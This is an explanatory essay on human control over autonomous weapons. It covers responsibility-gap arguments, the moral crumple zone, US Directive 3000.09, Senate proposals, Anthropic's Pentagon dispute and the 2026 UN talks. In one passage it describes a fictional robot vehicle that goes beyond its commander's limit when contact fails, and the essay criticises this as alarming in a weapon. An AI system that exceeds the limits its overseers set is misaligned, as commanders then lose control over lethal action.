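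The comparison can easily go the other way. If a nearby village starts to evacuate after launch, the commander's limits no longer fit the situation, while an officer with clear video and two minutes to look could call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say control doesn't depend on closeness in time or space. But in 2018 they thought that a robot left to start attacks by itself in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful control, because it could not respond to enough of what mattered.

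The definition does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. It sets no threshold, so an army could not use it to decide whether catching 80% of wrong nominations is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both of its conditions. Under meaningful control, someone can fairly answer for an attack, even if the attack is wrong.

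### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that with some weapons there would be nobody to answer. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no targeting error, and it has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. The argument then runs:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to enemies, whose families are entitled to know who killed them and why.
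2. The programmers aren't responsible. They may have warned the buyer about the risk, and a machine that learns can make choices they could not predict, much as grown-up children do things their parents never taught them.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the order to launch influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.
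5. So nobody is responsible, and using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, at least for today's weapons. Sparrow himself wrote that existing weapons were more like artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell may land in the wrong place. A drone that searches for tanks with image-recognition software has no reasons of its own. The commander in the valley can't predict which vehicle it will misidentify, but can know roughly how often it will make that mistake and can fairly answer for the decision to take the risk.

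Command responsibility supports this reply, though imperfectly. In international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A drone can't commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. A commander can still be guilty of their own decision, for instance if they launched a weapon knowing that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. Sparrow would say that it is unfair to punish a commander who took every reasonable precaution before the weapon failed in a way nobody foresaw, and he is right. But he also accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Whether autonomous weapons do so depends on how often their failures are unforeseeable.

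Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and can owe compensation even if no particular soldier is proven guilty. The United States, for example, paid compensation for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But a family can receive compensation without learning who made the decision or why. Payment also tends to depend on the government accepting blame, which the United States had not formally done four months after the Minab strike.

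*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument more completely and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Even so, one of Sparrow's points applies to software already in use. He noted that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision, if that person relies on information from an AI. A commander who approves a strike because a screen labels a school as a military base has made a decision, but the mistake came largely from the false label.

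### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents with complex automated systems and found that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which "protects the integrity of the technological system".

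An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists some of the people Elish has in mind: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of the Air France jet whose autopilot disconnected, and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the Uber driver but not the company. The Patriot officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown fits the same pattern.

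Sparrow's worry that nobody will be responsible can lead to Elish's worry that the wrong person will be blamed. When no one clearly deserves the blame, investigators, manufacturers and commanders may all find it convenient to blame whoever pressed the button. This gives an army a bad reason to keep a person in the loop, because an officer with ten seconds per target may prevent few mistakes but can still be blamed for them.

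Sometimes the person nearest to the mistake does deserve the blame. An inquiry could check by putting other trained officers in a simulator with the same screen, information and time to decide. If nine in ten of them also approve the attack, the main fault probably lies with the software, the data or the procedure. Blaming the officer is much fairer if nine in ten refuse.

### Mercy and frightened soldiers

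Accountability is only one argument for human judgment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one place. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software might have noticed a contradiction in the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But in close combat, Ramos argues, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and telling these apart requires an understanding of people that computing power does not provide.

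The story supports a more modest conclusion. A good officer with plenty of information made a mistake, then took responsibility at once. That is a reason to have software check the officer's decision and to keep an officer who can answer for it, but it is not evidence that the officer judges better than the software would.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument for the other side, that robots might obey the law of war more consistently than people do, though not perfectly. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it does not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that does not satisfy rules drawn from the law of war.

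This is a serious argument, since some atrocities do come from rage and panic. But a person controlling a drone from a bunker doesn't have to shoot first either. Much of the benefit therefore comes from distance rather than from removing the person. Removing the person still has some benefit, because drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and cause mistakes, as Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*.

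A machine also has to recognise a situation before it can apply the right rule. Suppose frightened soldiers wrongly shoot five of every 100 people who try to surrender. Software that never breaks a rule but recognises only 80 of the 100 surrenders would shoot the other 20.

Mercy is harder to fit into Arkin's argument, because it can mean doing less harm than the law allows. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a parapet holding up his trousers. The law would have let him fire, as it would a perfectly law-abiding robot. A programmer could add a rule against shooting people in that position, but someone would have to anticipate the situation. Another drawback of perfect obedience is that whoever controls the rules can loosen them for every robot at once, while a soldier can refuse an unlawful order.

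Article 36 also argues that handing judgments about civilian harm to machines would change the law as well as the outcome of individual attacks. An attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula defines what is excessive. People have to make a moral judgment, and the law develops as they argue about those judgments and choose to comply. This argument may be true, but it is a weak reason to prefer a human decision in cases where a machine would have harmed fewer civilians.

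Others object that letting a machine decide whom to kill is an affront to dignity, however accurate the machine is. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some circumstances but argues that such weapons fail to show respect for the enemy as a person. A reply to Sparrow, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that this supposed difference from accepted weapons is illusory. An artillery shell does not respect anyone either, and the soldier who fires it may never see who it kills. Human Rights Watch appeals to "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase from a long-standing clause in the law of war. Experiments cannot settle whether killing by machine is undignified, though surveys could show what the public thinks of it.

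Evidence could settle much more of the dispute over obedience. Researchers could show soldiers and software the same simulated encounters, including surrenders, wounded fighters, children with sticks and unlawful orders. The soldiers should include some who are rested, some who have missed a night's sleep and some who work by remote control. The researchers would then count wrongful shots and missed threats for each group. Judging by the Australian film experiment, people might not do well.

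Armies could also learn from attacks that pilots called off. For each one, the pilot would record the reason, and testers would run the software on the same video to see whether it would have called off the attack too. If it would have done so nearly every time, people add little to these decisions. If pilots often stopped for reasons nobody had thought to program, that would support Ramos's argument.

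### Operators as animal handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes treating operators of autonomous systems like military dog handlers. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but after months of training together can often tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants operators to join an AI system while it is still in training, see its training data and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. They would go with it on operations and have a say in how engineers retrain it. An officer could order an attack, but the handler would have to stop it if the system seemed too likely to harm civilians.

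This is a practical way to satisfy the tracing condition, because one person would understand the system and know that they will answer for it. Wood concedes that a fault can spread across a network to many machines, which doesn't happen with dogs, and that even an experienced handler can't be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. He also concedes that handlers may grow too attached, like the bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Wood suggests moving the same software from one machine to another, so that a handler who loses the machine keeps the partner. Nobody has yet tested whether the approach works.

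Armies now use up attack drones by the thousand, so a handler would have to know a version of the software rather than an individual drone, and each retraining could suddenly change how it behaves. Familiarity with a system that rarely errs can also make people less careful, and trying to make the system fail is probably the best protection against that. An army that gives its operators the title of handler without the months of training or the right to refuse will have created another moral crumple zone.

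### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "control" is the wrong aim because it implies constant supervision, which slows the machine and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. The paper prefers to extend to machines the practice of mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. A robot would work within limits that testers have certified, and the unit's existing chain of command would provide accountability.

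Their only example is fictional. A robot vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander orders it to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

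Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A drone that relaxed its limits in the same way to follow a tank a few hundred metres over a boundary could attack in the village that the commander drew the boundary to protect. The US directive instead requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or request input from its operator.

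The example also makes accountability look easier than it is. An army can court-martial a human subordinate who exceeds orders, but not a vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a machine. That is true, but tracing also requires that somebody in the chain understood that the vehicle might exceed the 5% limit if it lost contact. The commander's orders in the story contain no instructions for losing contact, so the commander may not have known.

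## What do governments and treaties require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war covers every weapon, however it chooses its targets. The US armed forces also follow a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, and government experts at UN talks in Geneva have agreed on some non-binding principles. US policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Geneva talks haven't produced a rule that does.

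### What a new US weapon has to pass

Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that searches a square for tanks with nobody able to intervene. Under Directive 3000.09, as the Pentagon reissued it in 2023, the drone has to go through these steps:

1. Lawyers review the planned weapon.
2. Three senior officials approve it before formal development starts. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
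3. Testers check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts.
4. Lawyers review it again, and senior officials approve it a second time before any unit receives it. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.
5. If the software changes, testers check that the weapon still works safely and as intended. A substantial change can send it back to the senior officials.

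The directive requires that the weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that trained operators be able to understand its controls and switch it on and off. A drone with no radio link could still pass, since people can exercise that judgment before launch. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so two officials could both follow it and reach different decisions about the same drone. One might approve it because its commanders are well trained and its searches last only ten minutes, while the other might refuse it.

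Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they don't select people as targets. The testing rules and the human-judgment standard still apply to all of these weapons. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

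### The rewrite ordered in June

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders cannot tell what has changed, if anything. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

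Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Even a small edit could change which weapons need senior review. If the new text let a "specific target group" include every tank of one model, the tank-hunting drone would count as semi-autonomous and could skip that review without any change to the drone.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should start work by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the Pentagon memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Its approved mission is to build and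 sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly. The command doesn't change any rule on human judgment, but it will probably send more weapons to the senior reviewers and increase the pressure on them to decide faster.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of this into law. Its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it involves. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the systems it covers would have to:

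- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safes that let a person take manual control
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

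The supervision rule looks stricter than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody can supervise after launch. How much stricter depends on what "allow" means. A drone that a pilot can call off until jamming cuts the link might comply, but a drone built without a radio, like the later versions of Russia's V2U, could not.

If the rule on records covers targeting software as well as weapons, it would have let investigators see what Maven displayed before Minab, and why. The repository could help tell the people who train crews about known faults, which did not happen with Patriot before 2003. Both depend on people reporting honestly, including about near misses that embarrass their own unit.

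The draft assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's independent test office. The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds, which would likely mean fewer or cheaper trials.

On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a version that tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the department. In the summer, Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate language would get through Congress. None of these provisions will bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

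### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

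The argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. A company that can alter or restrict a model might also leave a unit without the support it needs in the middle of an operation. The argument for Anthropic is that "lawful" is a weak limit when no law bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon is rewriting its own policy on them. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails.

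Federal courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

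These rulings are based on speech, security and the government's powers over suppliers. They don't settle whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to select targets without a person. A contract binds only one supplier, so the Pentagon could buy a different model for the same purpose.

### The UN text on human control

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

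From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on what a new instrument might contain. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) States should, among other things:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
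- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can reach after launch could comply by destroying itself. So even this draft, which was stronger than the final text, did not require a person in or on the loop. A commander who sent a drone into a well-chosen area for ten minutes could satisfy most of the list.

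The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. In a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that planners who pick out a particular formation have chosen a specific group of targets. But if they name only a class of target and the system decides which objects to attack, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. This is close to the US distinction between attacking three chosen tanks and attacking any tank in a square.

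The word "capable" makes the description broad. A drone that can select its own targets would presumably count even if its crew always turned that function off. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that identify and attack the target may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the description could then cover a sensor that is not a weapon, and it might not always be clear in advance which parts make up the weapon.

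### What the experts cut

The final report still calls for control and human judgment but gives less guidance on what they involve. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Norway, Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of language on reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted the loss of a requirement for human authorisation before a weapon's mission or targets change materially, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews of modified weapons. Days before the vote, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the rule that only a person could change a weapon's targets and mission.

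*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that US and Russian diplomats deleted the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The delegates' complaints confirm the deletion of the words. The claim about target review is harder to assess, because the December draft called for a human assessment of the legal obligations, not a review of each target.

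Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant, direct human control. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Under those readings, the text permits much of what armies already do.

### How a treaty became an "instrument"

Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for the CCW to move to negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining. Peru's ambassador had proposed a draft protocol by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that fewer states, 98, support a legally binding text or are open to negotiating one. The UN vote probably drew more support partly because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which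 need not be binding.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a pro-treaty account, describes how the text was weakened overnight. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By 3:30 a.m., after Russia objected to the word "negotiate", states would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding.

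The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The disputed word may matter less in practice than the argument over it suggests, because Russia and the United States could have vetoed a finished treaty anyway. But the experts must now work for two years without an agreed goal.

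| Country | Position in the 2026 talks | Voted against negotiations in October? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms and more work on how existing law applies | Yes |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of human control | Yes |
| Israel | Continue talks in the CCW without prejudging the result | Yes |
| China | Develop rules through consensus, with a mandate everyone can accept | No |
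| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the report and keeps broad support | No |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | Negotiate a binding protocol | No |

Belarus and North Korea cast the other two votes against. China's support for new rules may cover fewer weapons than it seems to. In a 2022 working paper for the group, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they keep learning by themselves. Hardly any weapon in use would meet that description, since an off switch would be enough to exclude it.

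Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997. Singapore's delegate raised the main objection in September, that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states best able to build these weapons. The landmine treaty partly supports both sides. Most countries joined and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia.

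The ICRC considers the most important missing rules to be bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable effects. A treaty among willing states could include both bans, but it would not apply to Russia's V2U drones.

### Who decides on nuclear launch

Governments have made stronger commitments on nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a similar pledge, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

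The 2022 pledge is broader than the 2024 one because it also covers the information that leaders receive. The Senate committee's ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate, and the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The difference matters when a president has only a few minutes to respond to a warning that software has classified as an attack. The president would make the decision, but the software would have supplied the main reason for it.

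### What an inspector could check

An auditor who works for the same government and can read its records could verify a good deal. A foreign inspector could verify very little:

| Rule | Auditor with full access | Foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and senior reviews (directive) | Yes, from the signed papers | No, unless the government releases them |
| Realistic testing (directive, Senate draft) | Yes, by repeating some tests | Only with the weapon and its current software |
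| Appropriate human judgment (directive, Senate draft) | Partly, from training records, orders and the time spent on each decision | No |
| Supervision, a means to stop and manual control (Senate draft) | Yes, by trying them, including under jamming | Partly, from the hardware |
| Target records and incident repository (Senate draft) | Yes, though unreported incidents are hard to find | No |
| Limits on area, time and targets (UN draft) | Yes, if units keep the mission files | No, because a user can change them after the visit |
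| No use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Anthropic's terms) | Yes, from logs of how staff use the model | No, and the company itself would need those logs |
| A human decision on nuclear launch | Yes, from procedures and exercises | No, because no state would open its nuclear command system |

If a drone has no radio or cable connection, its hardware can prove that nobody could have intervened, but hardware can't prove that somebody did intervene. If the drone has a radio, a software update could change the operator's role the day after an inspection.

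Records are more useful, because an auditor can check a small sample of them and learn a lot about the rest. If an auditor picked 300 of the 13,000 strikes in Iran at random and found a genuine record of human approval for each, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one strike in a hundred lacked such a record. This would show only that somebody approved each strike, not that they had checked the target.

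The CCW has no inspectors, and states are unlikely to show rivals their targeting files. A more realistic arrangement might be for each state to seal its mission records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. After a suspected unlawful attack, the state would open the relevant records to an agreed investigator, though it could still refuse.
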